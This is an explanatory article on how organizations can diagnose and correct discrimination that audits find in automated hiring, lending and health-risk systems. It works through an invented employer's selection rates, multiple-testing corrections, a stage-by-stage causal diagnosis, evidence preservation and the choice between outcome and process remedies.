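# Choosing corrections after an AI audit detects discrimination

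## What an audit finds and what a correction must do

A discrimination audit measures whether a decision system treats groups of people differently. Employers, lenders, landlords and insurers now make many of their decisions with software that scores or ranks applicants. An auditor can compare how women and men, or Black and white applicants, fare in the records of those decisions or in made-up test cases. If the auditor finds a difference, someone has to decide what to change, whom to pay and how much. Much of the law and arithmetic for making those choices is older than AI. American courts were awarding back pay to rejected job applicants decades before anyone screened résumés with a language model.

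A *disparity* is a measured difference between groups in a decision or its result, whatever its cause and whether or not it is lawful. US law has two main theories under which a disparity can be unlawful. *Disparate treatment* means treating a person differently because of a protected trait such as race, sex or age. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) collects 15 legal actions over algorithms. In one of these actions, a clear example of disparate treatment, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for workplace discrimination, alleged that iTutor's recruiting software rejected women over 55 and men over 60.

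*Disparate impact* is the disproportionate harm that a neutral-looking practice does to a protected group. Some statutes forbid it unless the defendant can justify the practice, though US federal law on disparate impact changed sharply in 2026. Rental applicants in Massachusetts brought a disparate impact claim against SafeRent, a tenant-screening company. SafeRent's scores used credit history, and the plaintiffs argued that this did the most harm to Black and Hispanic applicants with housing vouchers. Under this theory, they did not have to show that SafeRent had considered anyone's race.

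An invented employer will serve as the running example. It hires on the advice of a model, and an AI audit of its records gives these counts:

| Group | Applicants | Hired | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| B | 500 | 90 | 18% |

The *selection rate* is the share of a group's applicants whom the employer chooses. The *impact ratio* is the lower rate divided by the higher, here 0.18 / 0.30 = 0.60. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. The EEOC has called this four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb".

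Luck alone produces some gap between any two groups, and a test of *statistical significance* checks whether luck could plausibly explain the observed gap. If both groups had the same chance of being hired, the best estimate of that chance is the pooled rate, 390 hires out of 1,500, or 26%. The standard error, roughly the size of gap that luck would typically produce, is then √(0.26 × 0.74 × (1/1,000 + 1/500)), or about 0.024. The observed gap of 0.12 is 5 times that. Analysts usually start to doubt that luck explains a gap at about 2 standard errors, and luck would produce a gap as large as this one less than once in a million tries.

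The ratio and the significance test can disagree. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) illustrates the ratio with an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance. The ratio is exactly 0.80, the four-fifths line, but the gap is only 1.4 standard errors and could easily be chance. In an audit that Idiro Analytics (2026) prepared for Phenom, a recruiting-software vendor, the selection rates were 53.34% for Asian applicants and 46.17% for white applicants. The ratio of 0.87 clears the four-fifths line, but the two groups together filed more than seven million applications, so the gap is about 190 standard errors if each application counts as independent. Chance can't explain that gap, but a significance test can't show whether a difference of seven percentage points matters.

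According to Chien and colleagues, courts generally want a disparity that is statistically significant and large enough to matter, plus evidence tying it to the challenged practice. The invented employer's figures easily meet the statistical part of this standard, but they don't show what caused the gap.

### What "AI-driven audit" means in 2026

People use the word "audit" for several activities, which yield different evidence. The simplest is a statistical test on decision logs, in which software uses records of who applied and who advanced to compute rates and ratios like those above. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool without a yearly independent audit of this kind that reports impact ratios by sex, by race and by the two combined. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring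 systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe a program they built to automate those calculations.

The largest recent example comes from outside that law. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) summarizes a study of 4 million applications to 1,700 job postings, all screened with one vendor's tool. The researchers found that 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied to positions where the tool's recommendations failed the four-fifths rule for their group. When they pooled all the positions, the failure disappeared. A great strength of log tests is that they describe what happened to real people, but some published tables don't do this. The race figures in BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2026), which covers an AI interviewer from the company Eightfold, come from synthetic data.

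In a paired test, the auditor submits two applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, usually the name, and checks whether the decisions differ. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 language models this way, with 24,024 pairs per model, asking each model for a one-word decision on whether to call the candidate. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, chose candidates with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names. Every later model showed either no clear gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favor of Black-sounding names.

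Because nothing else varies within a pair, a reliable difference points to the signal as the cause, but the result may hold only for that particular signal. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews two studies of how test design affects measured bias. Tonneau and colleagues found, across 14.8 million prompts, that the size and even the direction of measured bias depended on which cue stood for the group. Vohra and Ravikiran found that asking a model to rank candidates instead of rating them could change results about as much as the demographic signal did. A paired test that finds no difference would also leave the gap between 30% and 18% unexplained, since names can have no effect on a model's decisions while it still rejects more of group B over, say, breaks in employment.

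AI agents run the newest kind of audit. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which one agent writes résumés with no signals of identity, then produces variants that signal sex, age, residence, language or disability. A model ranks the résumés against a job description. A statistical module computes nine metrics, and the program produces a report marking each result PASS, INVESTIGATE or FAIL. In a demonstration with 100 base candidates and five jobs, 86 of 90 results passed, four were marked INVESTIGATE and none failed.

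One of those four concerned the neutral résumés, which contained no group signal. Another concerned a variant that made the candidate an older woman with a disability, so an employer trying to fix the problem could not tell which of the three signals had caused it. Yashwant and colleagues want repeated trials before anyone relies on such results for legal purposes. There is also a case for not letting the language model do the arithmetic. The tool in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) computes its statistics with ordinary code and gives the model only the finished numbers to write up. When the developers let a model work from raw data instead, its report was wrong about one of the variables linking group to outcome.

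### An audit of Barcelona's employment agency

Even a thorough audit of real records can leave the main question open. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) examined about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy at Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, from September 2017 to September 2022. The agency's analysts search the commercial platform TalentClue, review the profiles it returns and send shortlists to employers. The audit report maps seven stages of this process, compares the candidates with the city's workforce, and gives impact ratios by salary, working hours, age, education and origin.

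The agency shortlisted women at lower rates than men for some types of job, even though women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired overall. For jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, it shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men, a ratio of 0.786. For full-time jobs, the ratio was 0.758. Over the five years, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points to 1.3, with no documented attempt to reduce it.

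The makeup of the candidate pool, the platform's filtering and the analysts' own choices could each have contributed to these results, and Galdón-Clavell states that the data cannot separate their effects. TalentClue let analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did. The 0.786 might therefore come from an analyst filtering by sex, which would be disparate treatment. It might equally come from a neutral search term that excluded more women, or from differences in experience, which the dataset does not include.

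The recommendations fit that uncertainty. They call for better data, written records of searches, more access to the vendor's documentation and continuous monitoring. They do not mention compensation or identify any woman whose application deserves a second look. A better search procedure today would do little for someone the agency passed over in 2017, when the gap was widest.

### Four jobs for a correction

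New York City's law requires only measurement. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) states that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results" and refers employers to other anti-discrimination laws. This gap matters in practice because Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio below 0.80 in 53% of the 116 published audits they could locate.

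A correction after an audit can stop the harm, change future decisions, compensate past victims, or restore the positions they lost. An organization can easily do one of these and mistakenly think the matter is closed.

Suppose the invented employer switches its model off the day the audit arrives. That stops the model's harm, but the employer still has to fill its next vacancy. If it goes back to human screeners, it may get a similar problem from a different source. The field experiment on which Gao and colleagues modeled their study found that large US employers called back applicants with white-sounding names 1.6 percentage points more often. If the employer buys a newer model, the gap may reverse. To change future decisions, it therefore needs a tested replacement as well as a decision to stop using the old model.

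Replacing the model, even with a flawless one, does nothing for the people in group B who lost a job because of the old model. Only money can make up for the wages they missed. A full remedy may also have to include a job offer, because money doesn't give them the post or the seniority they would have built up by now. If an employer pays every past victim but keeps using the model, the next round of hiring will produce new victims.

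Settlements tend to cover part of this list. Among the cases that Chien and colleagues collected, the Federal Trade Commission's order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid stopped harm by banning it from using facial recognition for five years. Its system had been especially likely to misidentify Black, Latino, Asian and female customers as shoplifters. Meta agreed with the Justice Department to stop using protected traits to target housing advertisements and to build a system that narrows the difference between the people eligible to see an advertisement and the people who do see it. It also paid the maximum civil penalty of $115,054, which goes to the government and not to people who missed an advertisement.

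SafeRent's settlement combined $2.28 million with a change in how the company screens voucher holders. The insurer Allstate, facing a claim that its credit scoring overcharged minority customers, agreed to a new pricing algorithm. But Allstate kept no record of its customers' race, so it could not identify and notify possible class members.

### What a remedy needs that detection does not

An auditor can detect a disparity with two selection rates and a standard error. Choosing a remedy requires identifying the cause, estimating what would have happened without it, and setting a rule for who bears the burden of the correction.

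An employer that does not know the cause of a disparity does not know what to change. A model that marks down applicants from certain postcodes needs a different correction from one that applies a license requirement that fewer people in group B meet. If the job requires the license, the model may not be what needs correcting.

What would have happened without discrimination is harder to establish, because nobody observed it. The Stanford study estimates that if its vendor's tool had recommended Black and Asian candidates at the rate of the most favored group, 40,000 more of their applications would have gone forward. That figure conveys the scale well, but it has gaps as a basis for payment. It assumes that the groups would have fared equally without discrimination, it counts steps to the next stage rather than jobs, and it does not show which applications the 40,000 were. The invented employer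 has the same difficulty on a small scale. It rejected 410 people from group B, and most of them would have been rejected even at group A's rate.

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, tries to move from group-level findings to individual decisions. The method scores each person twice, once as they are and once with the protected traits and their close stand-ins set to the advantaged group's values, and flags anyone whose result changes. On a standard set of census income data, reviewing the 5% of decisions the method ranked highest found 55% of the people whom the traits had harmed, compared with 6% for a review based on group membership. "Harmed" here means only that the model's own answer flips from no to yes. It does not establish that the person would have got a job, and Barach presents the tool as a means of detection and explanation, "not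 an automated remedy". Chien and colleagues find the same gap in the wider field, which lacks validated methods for measuring impact that can withstand legal scrutiny and support a calculation of damages.

Who should bear the burden of a correction is a question of law and fairness more than of measurement. Back pay comes from the employer, or perhaps from the vendor whose software made the recommendations. Gao and colleagues note that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class claims over its screening tool. Offering jobs is more awkward than paying money. If the invented employer has a fixed number of openings and offers some to people it wrongly rejected last year, fewer remain for this year's applicants, who had no part in what the model did.

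## Checking the finding and locating its cause

Before the invented employer changes its model or pays anyone, it has to make sure that 30% and 18% are the right rates to compare. The applicant pool comes first, because pooling different jobs can create a gap that exists in none of them. Suppose the employer was hiring for two jobs:

| Job | Group A: applied, hired | Group B: applied, hired | Selection rate |
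|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 750, 270 | 125, 45 | 36% for both |
| Office | 250, 30 | 375, 45 | 12% for both |
| Total | 1,000, 300 | 500, 90 | 30% for A, 18% for B |

Within each job, the two groups do equally well. The whole gap comes from group B applying more often for the job that is harder to get. The employer may still have steered people in group B toward office work through its advertising, but a new scoring model would not help them.

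Pooling results across jobs can also hide a gap, as it did in the hiring study that Stanford HAI summarized, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). The study examined software from pymetrics, which scores applicants on how they play a set of online games. Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. US guidelines apply the four-fifths rule to each job separately. The paper illustrates why with the example of a tool that recommends only men for doctors' jobs and only women for nurses' jobs, which could look balanced overall.

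Selection rates can't reveal that a group is missing from the candidate pool, because the missing people are in neither the numerator nor the denominator. In the Barcelona audit, Galdón-Clavell found no candidates aged 55 or over, although that age group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. Older workers may never have registered, searches may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them from the dataset.

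### Missing groups, small groups and misleading controls

Group membership is often missing too. About 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics data gave no race, and 24% of the Barcelona records had no gender. An employer can check how much this might matter by assuming the most extreme splits. Suppose another 300 people applied to the invented employer without stating their group, and it hired 78 of them. If all 78 hires belonged to group B and all 222 rejected applicants belonged to group A, the rates would become 29% for B and 25% for A, reversing the gap. Such a lopsided split is unlikely, but a gap of 5 standard errors doesn't rule it out, because the standard error measures only chance variation. Some auditors infer race from names and addresses instead, but *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) shows that this can shrink or inflate a disparity when the analysis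 includes control variables.

A separate problem is that a test can miss discrimination against a small group. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates how small a group can be and still show a significant disadvantage at the 5% level. If a system rejects half of all applicants, a group of 10 needs at least 9 rejections to reach that level. If it rejects 90%, even a group whose members are all rejected needs at least 35 people. If 40 of the invented employer's group B applicants are over 55, the standard error for comparing them with group A is about 7 percentage points, and a test would miss a true gap of 12 points more than half the time.

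*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends calling such a subgroup "unresolved" instead of cleared, and publishing its size and the smallest gap the test could have detected. If there is reason to suspect harm, the auditor then has to look at how the procedure works and which features it uses.

A small group can still yield a clear result. Barcelona Activa shortlisted 3.51% of its 285 non-binary candidates, or about 10 people, compared with 11.89% of men, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large. It forwarded none of the 285 to employers, but this is weaker evidence because it would have forwarded only one or two at the 0.518% rate for Spanish candidates.

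Control variables need the most judgment. Analysts add them to compare people who are alike in, for example, experience or education. But controlling for a variable can hide discrimination if discrimination helped to produce that variable. If the invented employer compared only applicants with the same model score, much of its gap might vanish, even if the scores had caused the gap. *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"* (2026) discusses occupation as a classic example. The usual advice is to drop any variable that the treatment could have changed. The paper warns that this can also mislead. Dropping occupation ignores the differences in people's occupations that would have existed without the treatment.

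*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, 2018) proposes a method for decisions that have a measurable goal, such as job performance for an employer. The analyst estimates how well each person would serve that goal, compares the groups while controlling only for that estimate, and then checks how much an unmeasured factor could change the result. If the only measure of performance is a biased supervisor's rating, the estimate will carry the same bias.

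Controlling for credit scores can hide the effects of past discrimination. In 2021, New York's financial regulator found no unlawful discrimination in the Apple Card after a regression analysis and a review of individual complaints. For each complaint, the bank could point to factors such as income, missed payments or credit score. Those factors explain the decision, but Chien and colleagues note that historical discrimination such as redlining can influence a credit score and then spread to every system that uses the score.

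### Testing hundreds of subgroups

An audit that covers sex, race, age bands and their combinations across several jobs can run 200 tests. Each test gives a *p-value*, the probability that luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. Auditors commonly flag any result with a p-value below 0.05. If the system treated every subgroup identically, they would still flag about 200 × 0.05 = 10 results. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.95²⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. With only 20 tests, it is still 64%.

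The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests and flags only p-values below 0.00025. This keeps the chance of any false flag under 5%, but it misses many real gaps. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) applies to subgroup audits, instead aims to keep the average share of false flags among all flags below 5%. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the one at rank *k* with *k*/200 × 0.05, finds the last one that falls at or below its line, and flags it and everything above it. Suppose these are the five smallest, and none of the other 195 falls below its line:

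| Rank | p-value | Line | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.00025 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.00020 | 0.00050 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.00080 | 0.00075 | Yes, because rank 4 passes |
| 4 | 0.00090 | 0.00100 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.00400 | 0.00125 | No |

Bonferroni would have flagged only the top two. Without any correction, the auditor would have flagged all five and probably several more.

The adjustment reduced the share of pymetrics positions showing adverse impact from 17.6% to 10.6% for Black applicants and from 6.1% to 0.8% for Hispanic applicants. The finding for Black applicants is therefore solid, but chance could explain most of the flags for Hispanic applicants. Bommasani and colleagues add that the uncorrected figures may matter just as much in enforcement, because the EEOC can choose to investigate a single employer. That seems right if the EEOC had some other reason to look at that employer. If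 it noticed the employer only because one result stood out among hundreds of tests, the p-value still needs the correction.

A correction for multiple testing cannot fix p-values that were already wrong. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes a simulated audit of 26 groups with about 38 people each. Two of the four methods tested produced far too many false flags, even with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

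### Finding the stage where the gap arises

Suppose the invented employer was hiring for only one type of job, so pooling different jobs did not cause the gap. An applicant passes through advertising, application, scoring, a cutoff and a human decision, and the employer can compute a separate ratio for each stage it recorded. Suppose 600 people in group A (60%) and 200 in group B (40%) scored above the cutoff, and managers then hired 300 of the 600 (50%) and 90 of the 200 (45%). The ratio of group B's rate to group A's is 0.67 for scoring and cutoff together and 0.90 for the managers' decisions. Multiplying the two gives the overall ratio of 0.60.

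The gap is about 7 standard errors at the scoring stage and only 1.2 at the managers' stage, but the smaller gap doesn't rule out discrimination by the managers. If group B had to meet a higher standard to pass the model, the group B candidates who passed should be stronger on average than those from group A, and managers who judged them fairly would hire them at a higher rate.

Checking the earlier stages requires outside comparisons. The employer can compare the people who saw its advertisement with the people it meant to reach, and its applicants with qualified workers in the area. Responsibility can be hard to assign even when it is clear which stage caused the discrimination. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes commercial AI tools for every stage, from writing the job description to predicting who will stay after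 being hired. When several companies supply the parts, each may see only some of the process.

Galdón-Clavell's audit is a detailed attempt to follow candidates through a real process, in these seven stages:

1. An employer sends in a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns an analyst.
3. The analyst chooses search terms.
4. The TalentClue platform runs the search.
5. The platform returns a set of profiles.
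6. The analyst draws up a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews and decides.

The records showed who was in the pool, which vacancies they matched and whom the analysts shortlisted. Women made up 51.5% of the pool, slightly above their 47.6% share of the city's workforce. The vacancies matched to women had a minimum salary €1,147 lower on average than those matched to men. This average was lower for women in 15 of 20 sectors, significantly so in 12, so differences between sectors cannot account for the whole gap. At the shortlisting stage, women's share fell significantly in four sectors, most sharply in real estate and architecture, where women were 27.0% of matched candidates but 14.6% of those shortlisted. Their share rose in healthcare and showed no clear change in the other 15 sectors.

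The audit therefore locates disparities in at least two stages, matching and shortlisting. It could not trace them further, partly because nobody had recorded the search terms, the profiles that the platform left out or the analysts' reasons. One of its figures also needs checking. The audit reports that the non-EU group had 242 members and that the agency forwarded 0.077% of them to employers. That rate is about one person in 1,300, so the 242 must count something else or be an error.

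### Causes and the corrections they point to

Once the employer knows the stage, it can test for particular causes. There may be more than one, so finding one is no reason to skip the remaining tests.

| Cause | Test that reveals it | Correction it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit use of the trait | Read the rules, features and filters; change only the trait and rerun the system | Remove the rule, then test for proxies |
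| A proxy for the trait | Add the trait to a test copy of the model and see whether the feature still predicts the outcome | Drop or replace a feature that adds nothing of its own |
| A biased training target | At equal scores, compare the groups on a better measure of the real goal | Retrain on a better target |
| Unequal measurement error | Remeasure a sample from each group with a more careful method | Repair or replace the measurement |
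| Unrepresentative data | Compare error rates by group on fresh cases; see whether more data from one group lowers its errors | Collect the missing data and retrain |
| An ill-chosen cutoff | Recompute the rates at other cutoffs; compare the later performance of people on either side | Move the cutoff to a level the job justifies |
| Human overrides | Compare recommendations with final decisions, by group and by reviewer | Require written reasons and review the overrides |
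| A prior difference in the pool | Compare job-related qualifications before any scoring | Check that the job needs the requirement; recruit more widely |

Explicit use of a protected trait is the easiest to prove. The age limits that the EEOC alleged in iTutor's software would show up in its rules, or in a test that changed only an applicant's date of birth.

Proxies are harder to identify. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) gives a toy example in which a bank predicts loan default from two seemingly innocuous variables. When an analyst adds marital status to the model, the predictive power of both variables falls to zero, which shows that they were only standing in for marital status. This test works well with a few variables, but a modern text model may have thousands of inputs that are each weakly correlated with the trait.

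Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, measured how much such traces matter. They took 1,112 real applications to a master's program, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They raised the men's scores by an average of *b* points, lowered the women's by the same amount, and trained a model on the altered scores. The model received no gender field, only other structured data and numerical summaries of the application documents. The researchers then rewrote each application in a male and a female version, changing names, pronouns and similar cues, and compared the model's scores. Their theory predicts an average advantage for the male version of

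−0.64 + 2*b* × 0.91.

The 0.91 is how much the rewriting changed the estimated probability that the applicant was a man. If *b* is 1, men have gained 2 points on women in the training data, and the model reproduces 1.82 of them. If the documents had contained no information about gender, the factor would have been 0 and the model could not have inherited the bias. Deleting the gender field from a model's inputs therefore does little if the text reveals the applicant's gender.

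Even with unaltered scores, the model slightly favored the female versions (−0.64). Isley and colleagues suspect missing information, since the bias almost disappeared when they gave models more facts, including data on how past students had performed. They apply the same reasoning to Amazon's internal hiring model, which marked down résumés containing words such as "women's". Most people attribute that to biased hiring decisions in the training data, but a model that lacks job-related facts correlated with gender could behave the same way. Biased decisions would call for a better training target and missing facts for better inputs, but a test that changes only the gender cues cannot distinguish between the two causes.

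Unequal measurement error can begin in a physical instrument. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, cite a 2020 study of oxygen sensors in intensive care. The sensors failed to show dangerously low blood oxygen three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. No adjustment to a model can recover what the sensor missed, so the correction has to start with the sensor.

The pymetrics system illustrates two other rows of the table. It learned what a good applicant looks like from at least 50 of the client's current employees, so if those employees were much alike, it could have learned too narrow a pattern. It also used a fixed cutoff of 0.5 to turn each score into a recommendation. When many people in one group score just below a cutoff, moving it slightly can change the ratio a lot. Whether to move it depends on how well the people just below it would do the job.

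Automated diagnosis can fail without warning. Roy and colleagues built a diagnostic program that correctly classified all 144 controlled cases in synthetic data with known causes. When they gave it the wrong list of possible proxies, it missed all 48 cases in which the model was the cause, and nothing in its output indicated a problem.

### A health-risk algorithm with the wrong target

The best-known case of a biased target comes from health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that hospitals used to choose patients for a program of extra care. By industry estimates, tools of this type scored about 200 million people a year in the United States. The study used the scores and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified for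 the program automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

The software did not use race. But at the 97th percentile, the cutoff for automatic qualification, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the cutoff. This raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

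The discrimination came from the software's prediction target, which was the next year's medical costs. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they faced more obstacles to getting care. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a test of its accuracy on costs would not have revealed the problem.

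To confirm this, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models that differed only in their target. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the model predicted total costs, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was better at finding sick patients but somewhat worse at finding expensive ones. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost model.

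The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. With the same inputs and training process, a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. That reduction comes from a test, and the paper describes only a plan to put the improvement into use.

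Human judgment had corrected much less. The patients who entered the program were 19.2% Black. Selecting randomly among patients with similar risk scores would have made that share 18.3%, and selecting those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) uses the same health data and data on arrests to show that extra inputs can make a model worse when its target is biased. Its main example is a model that predicts arrests as a stand-in for crime. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighborhood. That person probably committed fewer offenses but is more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighborhood therefore improves the model's prediction of arrests but worsens its prediction of crime. The paper's rule, proved for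 models in which the extra input has a linear effect, is to leave out an input if, with the other inputs held fixed, it rises with the stand-in and falls with the real outcome, or the reverse.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a tool that identified the biased target in the health data using 1,024 patients, about 3% of the total. That is encouraging for organizations with small datasets. But the hospital had recorded how sick each patient was, and an employer has no comparable record for people it never hired.

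### Suspending the system and keeping the evidence

Finding a cause can take months, and the invented employer may be screening about 40 more people from group B every month. If it discovers that a rule uses a protected trait, it should stop using that rule the same day, because an innocent explanation is unlikely. It should suspend the model if the gap remains after the checks on the pool, the missing data and the number of tests, since a rejection is hard to undo once someone else has the job. If a gap in a tiny subgroup is not significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, the employer should gather more data and examine the process, but it rarely needs to suspend the model.

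Whether to suspend the system also depends on what would replace it. A hospital that switched off its risk scores without a substitute might leave the sickest patients with no way into the program. An employer has milder options. It can stop automatic rejections and have people read every application, or it can keep computing scores but hide them from managers, so that investigators get new data without the scores affecting anyone.

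An employer can also suspend only some models. In the pymetrics data, about a quarter of the positions with adverse impact against Black applicants accounted for 80% of the affected applications. Forty-two of the vendor's models served more than one company, so an employer that suspends one of these should tell the vendor, which can warn the other companies.

Before anyone switches off or retrains the system, someone should copy it. Chien and colleagues describe investigators who must reconstruct old versions of a model from fragments of code and deployment logs. The employer should keep:

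- the model itself, its training data and target, and every cutoff with the dates on which it applied
- for a language model, the exact prompt and version
- each applicant's inputs, score and result at every stage, including the people whom a filter removed
- advertisements, search terms and filter settings
- each human decision, with the reviewer, the time and the reason
- group data, with a note of whether the person stated it or someone inferred it
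- the audit's own code and the full list of tests it ran, including those that found nothing

With a working copy, an investigator can rerun old applications and see what the system would have done if one thing had been different. Bommasani and colleagues did something similar when they asked pymetrics to run 1,000 past applicants through 495 of its models. The company had changed its infrastructure over the years and could produce results for only 939 of the applicants.

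## Deciding what to aim for: equal outcomes or a sound process

Suppose the employer in our example has checked its figures, suspended the model and kept a copy. It now has to choose an aim. An *outcome correction* meets a chosen target for how the groups' results compare, such as equal selection rates. A *process correction* changes how the employer makes decisions, regardless of the results.

"Equal rates" is a less definite instruction than it sounds, because the employer can reach them in at least three ways:

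| Route | Hired from A | Hired from B | Total | Selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 300 | 90 | 390 | 30% and 18% |
| Move 40 hires from A to B | 260 | 130 | 390 | 26% each |
| Add 60 hires from B | 300 | 150 | 450 | 30% each |
| Cut 120 hires from A | 180 | 90 | 270 | 18% each |
| Move 22 hires, to pass the four-fifths mark | 278 | 112 | 390 | 27.8% and 22.4% |

Moving 40 hires from group A to group B means 40 people in group A lose a job. Adding 60 hires costs the employer 60 salaries, and it may not have enough work for them. Cutting group A's hires takes jobs from 120 people and gives none to group B, yet it would count as a complete success if the only measure were the gap between the rates. Reaching the four-fifths mark takes only 22 moves, but it leaves a gap of 5.4 percentage points, which is still more than 2 standard errors.

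A process correction does not set any of these numbers in advance. If the employer removes a pointless penalty for breaks in employment, group B might end up with 100, 125 or 140 hires.

### Corrective and distributive justice

Philosophers since Aristotle have distinguished two kinds of justice, which can favor different corrections here. Under corrective justice, whoever wrongs someone owes that person repair. Distributive justice concerns how benefits and burdens should be shared, regardless of who caused the current distribution.

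Suppose group B would need 40 more hires to reach an equal hiring rate. The penalty for breaks in employment accounts for 15 of them, and a license that the job really requires accounts for the other 25. Under corrective justice, the employer is responsible for the 15 hires lost to the penalty. A distributive theory that values equality between groups requires closing the whole gap of 40, even though the license requirement is sound.

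Distributive theories also differ from each other. Binns (2017) asks whether a fair model should give everyone an equal chance of a benefit, minimize harm to the least advantaged, or match a world in which the discrimination never happened. Equal chances could mean either 26% for both groups or 18% for both. If group B is worse off, minimizing harm to the least advantaged rules out 18%, because that does nothing for group B. Matching a world without the discrimination is closest to corrective justice.

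### The case for correcting the process

The argument for process correction has three premises:

1. The right not to suffer discrimination belongs to individuals.
2. An employer does no wrong when a gap has causes outside its control.
3. Numerical targets lead employers to hire by quota.

If all three hold, the employer should repair its own procedure and accept whatever rates follow.

The first premise reflects what legal writers call *anticlassification*, the principle that nobody should sort people by race or sex, whatever the purpose. The rival principle, *antisubordination*, is that the law should protect disadvantaged groups from practices that keep them down. In *The American Civil Rights Tradition*, Balkin and Siegel (2003) ask which principle that tradition embodies. In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Ho and Xiang (2020) describe a sharp turn by US courts toward anticlassification. One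 of their examples is a ruling that a pension plan could not charge women more, even though women in the relevant population lived five years longer on average. The average was accurate, but it didn't hold for every woman who would have had to pay more. Similarly, hiring 40 more people from group B would meet a group target even if the model had wrongly rejected none of them.

But decision-makers who ignore group membership can also misjudge individuals. Ho and Xiang imagine a technology company that scores applicants partly on how many optional computer science courses they took. Minority students took fewer because they felt alienated in the classes, so the count predicts job performance well for the majority but hardly at all for them. A model without access to group membership applies the same formula to everyone and rejects strong minority candidates. A defender of the first premise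 can reply that the company should replace the count with a better measure, such as a sample of work. That is a good reply if a better measure exists, but if none does, using the same formula for everyone means that some people are judged less accurately because of their group.

The second premise applies the corrective view of justice to employers. Schools, housing and other employers may have produced much of the gap, and the hypothetical employer controls none of them. But *Second Redemption, Third Reconstruction* separates responsibility as causation from responsibility as obligation, and an employer can be obliged to address something it did not cause.

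The Duke Power Company illustrates this. As Justice Brennan later recounted, it had confined its Black employees to the labor department. From 1965 it let workers transfer out only if they had a high school diploma or passed two aptitude tests. The company had not caused the differences in schooling that made these rules exclude so many Black workers, but in 1971 the Supreme Court held the rules unlawful because they had a disparate impact and the company had not shown that they related to job performance. The premise therefore holds only in a narrower form. An employer is responsible for unnecessary barriers even when other people's conduct makes them harmful, but it has a defense if the gap comes from a requirement the job needs.

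An employer with a quota of 130 hires can meet it by choosing people for their group, without fixing the faulty model. A target can also fail to serve its purpose, as in Meta's agreement with the Justice Department to narrow the gap between eligible and actual audiences for housing advertisements. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, point out that the target counts views instead of viewers. An advertisement that 100 men saw once each and one woman saw 100 times would count as perfectly balanced by sex.

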